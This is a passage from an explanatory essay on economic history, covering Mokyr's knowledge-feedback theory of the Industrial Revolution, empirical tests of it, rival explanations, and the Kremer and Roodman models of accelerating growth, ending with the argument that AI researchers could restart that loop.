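Mokyr describes the world before 1750 as one of iron-making without metallurgy and medicine without microbiology. Ironmasters made good steel for centuries without knowing that its carbon content sets it apart from other iron. Three French scientists established this in 1786, but their paper had no immediate use. One historian remarked that only people who already knew how to make steel could have understood it. Cheap steel came seventy years later, when Henry Bessemer blew air through molten pig iron so that oxygen would burn off the carbon. A wider base of knowledge made this process possible but was not enough to produce it.

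In the nineteenth century, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died in childbirth if doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, and the Nobel Prize committee suggests that his advice might have had an effect sooner if he had been able to prove that harmful bacteria existed. Mokyr calls knowledge "tight" when people are confident of it and agree about it. A technique depends on tight knowledge to be accepted when its results are hard to see for oneself, as many medical results are.

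The history of canned food shows how a wider base helps improve a technique. Nicolas Appert found in 1795 that food kept for a long time if he heated it in sealed bottles, but neither he nor his imitators knew why. Louis Pasteur's work on microorganisms explained why in the 1860s, and scientists could then work out the best temperature for each food. One of them proposed heating canned peas to 242 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 232, and Mokyr reports that this cut the share that spoiled from 5 percent to 0.07 percent.

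Knowledge also has to reach the people who can use it. An idea may be nonrival, but someone in each factory that uses it must first hear of it, understand it and believe it. Mokyr calls the cost of doing so the *access cost*, which covers finding out that somebody has the knowledge, locating the cheapest source, acquiring the knowledge (by reading, visiting or hiring an expert), and checking that it is right. Lower access costs save inventors from repeating old work and make it easier to combine existing techniques, which is how many inventions come about.

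### From a column of mercury to the steam engine and back

The steam engine shows how each of the two kinds of knowledge can advance the other. Its history begins with seventeenth-century pump-makers, who knew that a suction pump could not raise water more than about ten metres, but not why. In the 1640s Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury. The mercury in the tube sank until the column was about 76 centimetres high, leaving an empty space above it. Torricelli concluded that the weight of the air pressing on the mercury in the dish held the column up. Mercury is 13.6 times as dense as water, so the same pressure should support a column of water 13.6 × 0.76 = 10.3 metres high, which matches the pump-makers' limit.

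René Descartes, among others, denied that a vacuum could exist. Around 1650 Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, built a pump that could remove most of the air from a vessel. In his best-known demonstration, teams of horses could not pull apart two metal hemispheres with almost no air between them. In another, he emptied a cylinder beneath a piston, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down even as a group of men pulled on a rope to stop it. The atmosphere could evidently do heavy work if someone had a cheap way to empty a cylinder.

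Denis Papin, who had worked on air pumps with Robert Boyle, described one in 1690. In a model, he boiled a little water in the bottom of a small cylinder, and the steam raised a piston. When he let the cylinder cool, the steam turned back into water, which takes up less than a thousandth of the space. That left a near-vacuum, which Guericke had used a pump to create, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down.

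Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Devon, had a full-size engine pumping water out of a mine by 1712. He made the steam in a separate boiler and cooled it quickly with a jet of water inside the cylinder. The atmosphere presses on each square centimetre with a force of about one kilogram, so a piston half a metre across could pull with up to two tonnes. Nobody has established that Newcomen had read Papin, so this is the least certain step in the chain. Mokyr himself stresses how little theory the first engine-builders had.

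They made up for some of that with measurement. In 1718 Henry Beighton published a table of the cylinder sizes needed to raise different amounts of water from different depths, and engineers used such tables throughout the century. Mokyr counts them as part of the epistemic base, though nobody could yet explain the numbers. James Watt later saved a lot of fuel by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder stayed hot. He knew the chemist Joseph Black, who had discovered latent heat (the heat that water absorbs as it boils), but Mokyr leaves open whether Watt owed his central insight to Black.

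Scientists then tried to explain how engines worked. Sadi Carnot noticed that high-pressure engines used less fuel than low-pressure ones, and in 1824 he used the difference to work out an early version of the second law of thermodynamics. James Joule, who came from industrial Lancashire, measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. By 1850 Rudolf Clausius had reconciled the two results. William Rankine's manual of 1859 put the new science into a form that engineers could use, and many better engines followed. The physicist John Ziman observed that mathematicians could have derived the first law of thermodynamics from Newton's mechanics decades earlier, but that it was discovered only because engineers worried about the price of coal.

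Technology also helped science by providing instruments. Joseph Lister's microscope of 1830 reduced image distortion from 19 percent to 3 percent, and Pasteur and Robert Koch later used microscopes like it to establish that germs cause disease. Sometimes a machine settled a dispute by working. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb declared that no flying machine would ever carry anything heavier than an insect. The Wright brothers flew two years later, and their success inspired much of the research that turned aerodynamics into a science.

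### What set the loop going

Scholars and craftsmen had coexisted for thousands of years without producing such a loop, so Mokyr has to explain why it started in eighteenth-century Europe. He credits a change in beliefs, which he traces to the English philosopher Francis Bacon. Bacon argued in the early 1600s that people should study nature in organized teams to improve the material conditions of life. Mokyr calls this the *Baconian programme*. It inspired the founders of the Royal Society in London, but for a long time it produced few practical results. The Scottish chemist William Cullen promised manufacturers that chemistry would improve their methods, but as late as 1790 the best chemists could not tell a dyer why colours faded. Mokyr admits that scholars often claimed to be useful mainly to attract patrons, but those claims still affected which questions they worked on.

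Mokyr uses the term *Industrial Enlightenment* for the eighteenth-century movement that put Bacon's programme into practice. Its members tried to find out why techniques worked and to make useful knowledge easier to obtain. The engineer John Smeaton built model waterwheels and measured which designs performed best under which conditions, whether or not he could explain the results. Denis Diderot's *Encyclopédie* described crafts that had been trade secrets. The Society of Arts in London awarded more than 6,200 prizes to inventors between 1754 and 1784, and refused to consider anyone who had taken out a patent. Not all of this knowledge reached its intended audience, and Voltaire joked that everyone read the useful new books on agriculture except the farmers.

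In *A Culture of Growth* (2017), Mokyr argued that the movement could grow in Europe because the continent was unusual in being politically divided but intellectually united. Scholars across Europe exchanged letters and books in a network they called the *Republic of Letters*. It worked as a market for ideas, in which scholars earned reputations for good ones. Europe's many rival states made new ideas hard to suppress, since a writer banned by one ruler could move or publish elsewhere. A single empire could have silenced him everywhere, and in a small isolated state he would have had few readers. Mokyr thinks that China, with one central government, gave unorthodox thinkers less freedom.

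Someone also had to build the machines. Watt's engine depended on John Wilkinson's ironworks, which had the tools and workers to bore a cylinder accurately. Mokyr regards Britain's supply of such craftsmen, most of whom learned as apprentices, as a major reason why it industrialized before France. He doubts that the education of the average worker mattered much. Scandinavians were more literate than the British but industrialized later. A few thousand exceptionally skilled engineers, mechanics and chemists may have been enough, as long as they could talk to one another and to the scholars.

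The last condition is that people who stood to lose from new technology could not stop it. In 1776, workers asked the House of Commons to suppress the spinning jenny, which threatened their livelihoods. Parliament refused this request and many later ones, and soldiers put down the Luddite riots. Nuvolari notes that other European governments were more willing to compromise. The Nobel Prize committee credits Parliament with helping rival interests reach compromises that benefited both sides, but this understates how harshly the wool workers were treated. Resistance was more successful in the West of England, where crowds attacked the machines and magistrates often sided with them. That region lost its lead in wool to Yorkshire.

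Mokyr lists many conditions for an event that happened once, so it is hard to know which were necessary. He acknowledges that some countries having an Enlightenment and later becoming rich does not prove that the Enlightenment made them rich. Robert Allen, his best-known critic, puts more weight on Britain's high wages and cheap coal.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Mokyr describes the change as a switch from negative to positive feedback. But two kinds of knowledge can help each other without making growth last, let alone speed up. Mokyr himself says the system becomes unstable only "for certain levels of the parameters". He does not write down the parameters, and he complains that economists' models of the Industrial Revolution leave out the interplay between the two kinds of knowledge. The following equations illustrate his idea but are not his own model.

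Let P be the stock of propositional knowledge and T the stock of techniques, and suppose that

new propositional knowledge per year = P^a · T^b

new techniques per year = P^c · T^d,

leaving out the constants that set the pace. The exponents a and d show how much each kind of knowledge helps to produce more of itself. Both are below 1, so neither kind can sustain its own growth rate alone. The links between the two are b, the help that techniques give to science, and c, the help that science gives to techniques.

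Dividing the first equation by P gives the growth rate of P, which is T^b / P^(1−a). It rises only if the top of the fraction grows faster than the bottom:

b × (growth rate of T) > (1 − a) × (growth rate of P).

In the same way, the growth rate of T rises only if

c × (growth rate of P) > (1 − d) × (growth rate of T).

Multiply the two left-hand sides together, and the two right-hand sides, and the growth rates cancel. Both kinds of knowledge can therefore keep accelerating only if

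b · c > (1 − a)(1 − d).

With a = d = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.25. The left-hand side is 0.16 if b = c = 0.4, so growth fades, and 0.36 if b = c = 0.6, so growth speeds up. The table shows the growth rate of knowledge when P and T start out equal and growing by 2 percent a year.

| Year | b = c = 0.4 | b = c = 0.5 | b = c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
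| 250 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 400 | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 2.0% | infinite |

The feedback is positive in all three columns. When b = c = 0.4, doubling both stocks multiplies the yearly flow of new knowledge by 1.87, not quite enough to maintain the growth rate. When b = c = 0.6, the flow rises by a factor of 2.14. A small difference in the strength of the links determines whether growth fades or explodes, but the effect takes a century or more to become obvious.

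Because b and c are multiplied, a strong link in one direction cannot make up for a missing link in the other. If craftsmen never hear what scholars have learned, c is zero and growth fades however much the scholars learn from workshops. This fits Mokyr's emphasis on bringing the two groups together. Lower access costs alone may not have been enough. If they only doubled the flow of new knowledge from any given stocks, growth would be faster at first but would still fade as long as b · c was below the threshold. The permanent change Mokyr describes required the links themselves to become stronger.

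When P and T are equal, the illustration reduces to the idea production function with constant research effort and φ = a + b, so the three columns correspond to φ = 0.9, 1 and 1.1. Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.4 for the modern American economy, far below all three. The two accounts are still compatible because the illustration holds research effort fixed, whereas rising effort can keep growth going even if the feedback is well below the threshold. Two centuries of growth therefore don't show that Mokyr's loop became strong enough to sustain itself.

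## Does the historical evidence support Mokyr's account?

Mokyr argued mainly from cases, such as the steam engine and canned food, so critics could ask how typical they were. But his account also implies a testable prediction. If the feedback turned positive during the Industrial Enlightenment, technical works that drew on science should have become more original than other technical works around the middle of the eighteenth century. The same should hold for scientific works that drew on technology. Economic historians have now tested this directly, along with related predictions about towns, workers and productivity.

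### Two centuries of title pages

*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (Julius Koschnick, 2026) uses about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Publishers of the time filled the title page with a summary of the book, averaging 55 words, so a title can serve as a short abstract. Koschnick classified 6,266 works as propositional knowledge (physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias) and 4,784 as prescriptive knowledge (technical manuals, navigation, instruments and patents). He left out medicine and biology. Each of his main results uses only about 3,000 works.

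Books of this period lack the citations that researchers now use to trace influence, so Koschnick relied on wording. He used a language model trained on historical English, in which a "fire engine" is a steam engine, to score how close any two titles are in meaning. A title's innovativeness is its similarity to works in its field over the next twenty years, divided by its similarity to earlier works in the field. For example, a treatise on pumps that scored 0.66 against later works and 0.60 against earlier ones would have an innovativeness of 1.1, meaning that later works resembled it more than earlier ones did. To measure spillovers, Koschnick compared each title with its closest predecessors. A manual on mills received a spillover from science if it was closer to recent scientific works than similar older manuals had been.

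The table shows how much more innovative a work was, on average, if it received twice as much spillover from the other kind of knowledge. (The percentages for 1740–1759 are conversions of his published coefficients.)

| Period | Technical works that drew on science | Scientific works that drew on technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1640–1719 | less innovative | no clear difference |
| 1720–1739 | changing sign | no clear difference |
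| 1740–1759 | 8.8% more | 9.5% more |
| 1760–1779 | 10.6% more | 8.3% more |

The timing is close to what Mokyr predicted. The early negative results also make sense, since much of the theory was wrong and some applications were uneconomical. Koschnick's examples include a burning glass for melting metals and a machine for distilling drinking water on ships.

Koschnick tested other explanations for this pattern. He compared works only with others from the same field and year, so a general change in publishing can't explain it. He also measured spillovers from every other subject in the catalogue, from poetry to law, and none had as large an effect in 1760–1779 as science and technology had on each other. The results for the late eighteenth century also held when he had a language model rewrite all the titles in a plain style. He still calls the results associations, not causal effects. None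 of these checks would rule out the possibility that unusually able authors both read more widely and wrote more original books.

The measures are also noisy. For patents from 1720 to 1799, the correlation between innovativeness and later citations is only 0.02. Koschnick calculated both innovativeness and spillovers from the same few dozen words, so errors in one may carry over into the other.

Even if Koschnick's results are right, they don't establish Mokyr's full claim, because links that are positive in both directions can still be too weak to sustain growth. His percentages compare individual works and don't measure how fast the stock of knowledge grew, so they can't show whether the links were strong enough. His results also stop in 1779, because he needs twenty later years to judge each work, and the wave of inventions that Mokyr most wants to explain came after 1820.

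### Readers in France, mechanics in England

If useful knowledge mattered for growth, places with more of it should have grown faster once there was new technology to adopt. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) tested this with a publisher's record of 7,081 French subscriptions to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. Of the 193 towns in their data, 85 had at least one subscriber. The populations of these towns grew by about 67 percent on average between 1750 and 1850, compared with 30 percent for the others. Among towns of similar size, and in some tests similar location, those with subscribers were 16 to 28 percent larger in 1850 than they would have been if they had grown only as fast as those without. Between 1700 and 1750, before French industrialization, the difference in growth was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

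Literacy did not predict growth, which fits Mokyr's view that a skilled minority mattered more than the average worker. In a survey of 14,000 French firms from the 1840s, firms in regions with many subscribers to the Encyclopédie were more productive, but only in industries where technology was changing quickly.

The edition dates from 1777–1779, so early industrial growth could have created the demand for it. But towns that had a scientific society before 1750 also grew faster afterwards. Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign of where scientifically minded people lived, not as a cause of the growth. They call knowledge a "proximate" cause, since culture or geography may explain why such people lived there.

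Lukas Rosenberger goes further in his doctoral thesis, concluding that the encyclopedias themselves made towns grow. He bases this on differences in supply, since encyclopedias were easier to get in towns with a bookseller who could buy wholesale from the publisher. He studied both Diderot's work and the *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers*, a huge account of industrial techniques by the French Academy of Sciences. If he is right, writing down technical knowledge and selling it widely itself contributed to growth, as Mokyr's argument about access costs implies.

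In *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) asked why some English counties industrialized and others did not. They measured mechanical skill by the share of men over 60 in the 1851 census who worked as mechanics or toolmakers, most of whom had been apprentices in the 1790s. If this share was 10 percent higher in a county, the share of its male workers employed in textiles in 1831 was about 21 percent higher. Counties where wages had been 10 percent higher in the 1760s had a textile share 44 percent lower. Skill, wages and access to markets explain about 70 percent of the variation between counties, and literacy and banks add almost nothing to the explanation.

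Growing textile mills might have attracted or trained the mechanics, rather than the mechanics helping the mills to grow. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers had charged their apprentices a generation earlier, which were low where skilled masters were plentiful. The variation in skill that these fees predict had a similar effect on textiles. But the data cover only 41 counties, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The wage effect could plausibly be less than half as strong as estimated.

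This is good evidence for Mokyr's claim that industrialization needed skilled craftsmen, but weak evidence on whether those craftsmen needed science. Squicciarini and Voigtländer cite a sample of 759 skilled British engineers and mechanics, more than half of whom had joined a scientific society or published on their work. Walker Hanlon has argued that engineers became the first professional inventors in this period. In Koschnick's data, however, technical works by engineers drew no more on science than other technical works did in 1740–1779, and a positive link appears only when he extends the period to 1800. The writers who drew most on science belonged to the Society of Arts or the Royal Society.

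### When did English productivity start to grow?

Wages alone are a poor guide to early productivity. After a plague, the survivors had more land each and earned more, even if production methods had not improved. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) corrects for such population changes and finds no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1600. It estimates that productivity then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. A 2023 draft put these rates at 3 and 6 percent, with the rise starting in the 1770s, so the figures are not firm.

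Mokyr's loop can't explain why productivity began to grow around 1600. Bacon had not yet published his programme for useful science, and in Koschnick's data, borrowing from science was still associated with less original technical work a century later. The loop could explain why growth sped up after 1800, if better knowledge took several decades to reach enough workshops to affect the whole economy. Mokyr was in any case trying to explain why growth lasted rather than why it began.

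### Wages, coal and colonies

Robert Allen explains the same inventions by their profitability. Suppose an engine replaces ten workers and burns a ton of coal a day. If workers earn a shilling a day and coal costs five shillings a ton, the engine saves its owner five shillings a day. If workers earn half as much and coal costs twice as much, the owner loses five shillings a day, so nobody will bother to develop the engine. Vries (2017) quotes Allen's conclusion that Britain adopted the new machines "because labour was expensive and coal was cheap" in *A Market for Ideas?*, a review of Mokyr's book. According to Vries, Mokyr replies that people innovated in many industries and countries where these prices were quite different.

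The county results show that textile machinery spread where wages had been low, but a pattern within England can't refute Allen's argument, which compares Britain with other countries. Comparing England with France, Kelly and colleagues argue that French workers were no cheaper after accounting for how much they produced, and that highly skilled workers cost considerably less in England.

The disagreement about coal is smaller than it first appears. Kelly and colleagues found that coal had no direct effect on the location of textile mills, many of which still ran on water power. But a county twice as far from a coalfield had about a quarter fewer mechanics. They think coal mattered because it was a cheap source of heat, which let English metalworkers build up their skills over centuries. This makes coal one reason Britain had the people to build the machines.

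Kenneth Pomeranz gave coal a larger role in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as Western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. In his view, Europe then pulled ahead largely because Britain had coal close to its industries, and because American colonies supplied cotton, sugar and timber that would otherwise have needed scarce European land. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land, which lends his argument some support.

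Mokyr (2007), in *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that living standards in Europe and China may have been similar in 1750, but argues that their prospects differed because Europe had an Enlightenment and China did not. He adds that Spain and Russia, where the Enlightenment met long resistance, industrialized late. Spain also had colonies, so colonies alone were not enough for early industrialization.

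### Laws and attitudes

Douglass North and Barry Weingast offered a different, political explanation. They argued that the settlement after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made property safer because the Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament's consent. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, objects that the great wave of inventions began some seventy years later. Patent law doesn't explain the timing either, since England had it from 1624 but the number of patents showed no upward trend until the middle of the eighteenth century. Mokyr also argues that secure property mainly encourages trade, which in his account can't sustain growth.

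The objection about timing also applies to Mokyr's account. More than a century separates Bacon from the spinning jenny, and Vries points out that growth began decades after the Enlightenment. If a change in beliefs can take that long to affect growth, a constitutional change can too. A better argument against the political explanation is that, on the new estimates, productivity began to grow almost a century before 1688. In France, too, towns with many *Encyclopédie* subscribers grew faster both before and after 1800, despite the Revolution. Institutions could still matter, and Mokyr himself gives Parliament a role.

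Deirdre McCloskey agrees with Mokyr that ideas mattered, but she thinks the decisive change was that people began to respect merchants and inventors and to leave them free to try things. She thinks science hardly mattered to most of the economy until the twentieth century. Mokyr considers this exaggerated and points to steam engines, gas lighting and hydraulics as counterexamples. Nobody has yet run a good test between the two accounts. Koschnick found that technical works benefited less from borrowing from books on business than from borrowing from science, but a new respect for merchants need not have changed the wording of technical works.

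### Did the inventors need science?

Many historians of science share McCloskey's doubts. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, the historian David Wootton describes their standard view that the key machines came from tinkering. Wootton himself sides with Mokyr, though he thinks Mokyr underrates the printing press. Mokyr grants that many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience. He also admits that decades of fascination with electricity produced little of economic value before the telegraph, apart from the lightning rod.

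Koschnick's patent evidence fits this concession well. In 1760–1779, patents that drew on science were more innovative in industries including engines, metallurgy, mining and pottery. But for the same period he found no significant effect in textiles, which included cotton, the best-known industry of the early Industrial Revolution.

Mokyr replies that skilled artisans had existed for centuries, in Asia as well as Europe, without starting an industrial revolution, so something new had to reach them from outside. Even an incorrect theory could help. Physicists' early predictions about waterwheels were usually wrong, but they gave Smeaton and other engineers definite questions to test. Traditional wheels had captured 30 to 40 percent of the water's energy, and the best new designs captured 60 to 80 percent.

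The waterwheel example shows that science could help inventors in this indirect way, but not that they generally depended on it. Mokyr's claim that craft improvement would have run out without science is plausible, but it is a counterfactual that British history can't test directly.

### Necessary, sufficient or one cause among several

Mokyr thinks it highly unlikely that modern growth could have begun without the Enlightenment. Vries observes that Mokyr doesn't really discuss whether the Enlightenment was enough on its own, and doubts, with good reason, that it was. Parts of Italy and central Europe took part in the Enlightenment without leading in growth. France had excellent scientists and many skilled artisans, yet Mokyr notes that for decades it seemed unable to build steam engines without help.

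It is harder to judge whether the Enlightenment was necessary. The quantitative studies compare books, towns or counties within England or France, and both countries had an Enlightenment. The studies can show that more useful knowledge went with more innovation or growth, but not what would have happened without an Enlightenment. Evidence from later industrializers can't settle the question either, because those countries could adopt British machines and hire British mechanics.

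The evidence best supports the more modest claim that useful knowledge was an important cause that worked in combination with others. In Squicciarini and Voigtländer's data, the presence of noble families, a rough sign of local wealth, was associated with faster growth only in places that also had many Encyclopédie subscribers. In Koschnick's data, technical works benefited more from drawing on science when their language was close to that of precise measurement.

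Whether knowledge is sufficient for growth or is one cause among several makes a large difference to a forecast. If it were sufficient, a large increase in knowledge would speed up growth anywhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on what else is scarce at the time. Suppose a region knows how to build 100 new machines but has only enough mechanics to build 20. Doubling its knowledge would still leave it building 20, while doubling its mechanics would let it build 40. Eighteenth-century Britain had skilled mechanics, cheap coal, a large internal market and a Parliament that usually sided with inventors, so a forecaster can't infer from its experience how much growth new knowledge would bring without them.

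## Did growth speed up in the past because more people were adding ideas?

Michael Kremer's explanation of the long acceleration of growth requires far fewer conditions than Mokyr's. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he argues that growth sped up because larger populations had more inventors, whose inventions let the population grow further. This loop broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. Some economists expect AI to restart it.

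### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Twice as many people then find twice as many ideas, and because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use them. With p for population,

growth rate of A = g · p,

where g measures how inventive the average person is. This is Romer's equation with the whole population doing research.

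New ideas raise the output of food, but the amount of land is fixed, so output per person falls as more people share it. If land's share of output is one third, then

income per person = A / p^(1/3).

Kremer combined this with the theory of Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows whenever people have more than they need to get by. Growth in numbers then brings income back down to subsistence. For income to stay there, p^(1/3) has to grow as fast as A, so a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people, who are no richer than before. This gives

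growth rate of population = 3 × growth rate of A = 3g · p.

When the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so if nothing interfered, this would be a Type II explosion.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian step. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries with different land and technology before industrialization, and found that better technology had led to larger populations but not noticeably richer ones.

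In Kremer's model, the relevant population for any place is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach it. Kremer pointed out that Belgium is richer than Zaire because it makes better use of technology from all over the world, not because it has more inventors. For the same reason, the model can't explain where a takeoff will begin. By Kremer's figures, China had 225 million people in 1750 and Europe had 140 million, yet Europe industrialized first. Mokyr's account of beliefs and institutions addresses why the takeoff began there.

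### A million years of population

Kremer assembled estimates of world population back to one million BC. The table gives some of them, with the population growth rate from each date to the next date in his data. The last column shows the rate implied by his finding that the growth rate rose by about 0.52 percentage points for every extra billion people.

| Year | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Predicted growth (% a year) |
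|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 0.00007 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

A single number roughly reproduces the growth rate from the first farmers to the 1960s. Events such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquest of China interrupted growth for long periods, but it then returned to its rising trend.

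Technology might instead have sped up by itself, with each idea leading to several more, regardless of the number of people. Kremer calculated that φ would then have to be about 4 to fit the population data. But technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War. With φ = 4, that doubling would have made its growth rate eight times higher, and no such increase occurred.

### Lands cut off by the sea

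One of Kremer's tests uses the end of the last ice age. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between Eurasia, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. For more than ten thousand years, almost no ideas could pass between them. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the largest one had the most inventors and should have advanced the fastest.

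When Europeans restored contact after 1492, the regions ranked as the model predicts. Eurasia and Africa, which Kremer counted together, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia had only hunters and gatherers, with 0.026 per square kilometre. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked boomerangs, stone tools with handles and even a way to make fire. Its people had once made bone tools but lost the skill. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

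If size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have fallen into this order by chance only one time in 24. That is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and size brings other advantages, such as more wild plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fit the Americas poorly. When Kremer chose g to match Eurasia and Africa, the model implied a population density for the Americas only about a sixth of his estimate.

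### How the loop broke

The loop requires population to keep up with technology. With land's share at one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to hold income at subsistence. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population has to grow by only 0.3 percent, which people can easily manage. When technology improves by 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent. World population has never grown that fast; its growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968. Once technology improved too quickly for population to keep up, income per person began to rise.

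Richer people then had fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Kremer lists several reasons, including the spread of education and higher wages, especially for women, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising children. In his full model, the acceleration therefore brings about its own end, because extra output no longer leads to more people and thus more inventors.

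*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses a model of this family to reproduce both thousands of years of nearly stagnant living standards and the sudden rise that followed. After the break, research effort kept growing because populations were rising and a larger share of people went into research, but its growth rate stopped rising. In semi-endogenous models, research effort that grows at a steady rate produces steady economic growth. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, points out in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that these models are therefore consistent with the absence of a rise in growth since 1880.

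### A date for infinity

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve like Kremer's to 2,000 years of population estimates. They extended it and announced, presumably as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Within a decade, population growth had begun to slow.

World output has slowed much less than population, and the economist David Roodman tried the same exercise with it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated world output from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people living on about $400 a year each produced $1.6 billion, to 2019, when the total was $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). His model is, in essence,

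growth rate of output = s · Y^B + random shocks,

where Y is output and s is a constant. With any B above zero, this too is a Type II explosion. The shocks stand for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and each of them affects everything that comes later. Roodman had hoped that this randomness would make the explosion avoidable.

It did not. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by 46 percent each time output doubles. In the fitted model, starting from 2019, output is almost certain to become infinite, with a median date of 2047, give or take 16 years. Other choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060, and fitting the model to population alone gave 2175.

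Most of the historical figures lie close to the middle of the paths that the model generates, but the exceptions come at important moments. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, and growth in recent decades has been unexpectedly low. Without the model's random shocks, an explosion in 2047 would require the world economy to have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but it grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019.

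In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account, Roodman (2020) takes the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model will eventually matter, so he does not expect output to become infinite. New techniques take time to spread, for example, and natural resources can run out. When he let growth use up resources in a simulation, explosive growth turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be much less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

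### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps?

The ancient data are the weakest part of this work. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that growth had been accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and he thinks a single jump in the growth rate around that time fits the evidence at least as well.

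Kremer's own appendix shows that the early acceleration depends on which population estimates are used. With 170 million people in AD 1, population grew by 0.037 percent a year over the previous ten thousand years and by 0.061 percent a year over the next fifteen hundred. But the demographer John Durand put the population at about 300 million in AD 1 and 510 million in 1500. With his figures, and the same 4 million at the start, growth slowed from 0.043 to 0.035 percent a year.

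Garfinkel also objects that newer estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find may stop the model from accelerating at all. In Kremer's general version, the growth rate of population is proportional to

p^(λ − (1 − φ) × land's share).

With λ = 1 and land's share at one third, the exponent falls to zero when φ is −2, and growth no longer rises with population. Bloom and colleagues' published estimate of φ for the modern American economy, about −2.1 (their working paper had −2.4), would make the exponent slightly negative. But if land's share is a tenth, which Kremer considers when he adds capital to the model, the exponent is still 0.69 with φ at −2.1. The objection therefore depends on how much land limited output, and on whether a value of φ from the twentieth century applies to the Stone Age.

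Roodman replied to Garfinkel in the comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. He argued that B doesn't have to equal 1, the value Kremer's simple model implies, because any B above zero leads to an explosion. Another commenter noted that a theory of separate jumps has more adjustable numbers and fits the data after 1500 badly, since growth kept rising for centuries. Roodman conceded that growth may have come in episodes, all of which may be over.

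Even if growth sped up in separate jumps, there could still be another one. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes (hunting, farming and industry), each much faster than the last. Extrapolating from these, he suggested that the economy might double in days or weeks in the next mode. With so few past jumps to extrapolate from, that is little more than a guess. Holden Karnofsky, who has relied on the accelerating trend in his own arguments about AI, calls its fit to the data "reasonable (though ambiguous)" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

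### Machines in place of children

The argument that AI could restart the loop depends more on why the loop stopped than on ancient population counts. Extra output stopped producing extra researchers because people chose to have fewer children. If machines can do research, a richer economy can buy more of them. In Davidson's version of the argument, as summarized in *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), more ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would lead to more ideas.

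Roodman illustrates why this matters with an economy that can reinvest in everything it uses, including labour. It starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles its labour and capital, and also its technology, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy then triples all three, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If labour grew only at a rate set by births, it could slow the whole process.

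Machine researchers could also be added faster than human ones, since children need two decades or more before they can do research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the cost of hardware that performs as much computation as a human brain at about $15,000. That figure rests on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation the brain does, and hardware alone cannot do research. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that land, energy or regulation could become the new limit, as land was for Malthus. Companies will also buy machine researchers only if they expect to profit from them, whereas people in the old loop had children without any thought of raising the world's research output.

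### If the population shrinks

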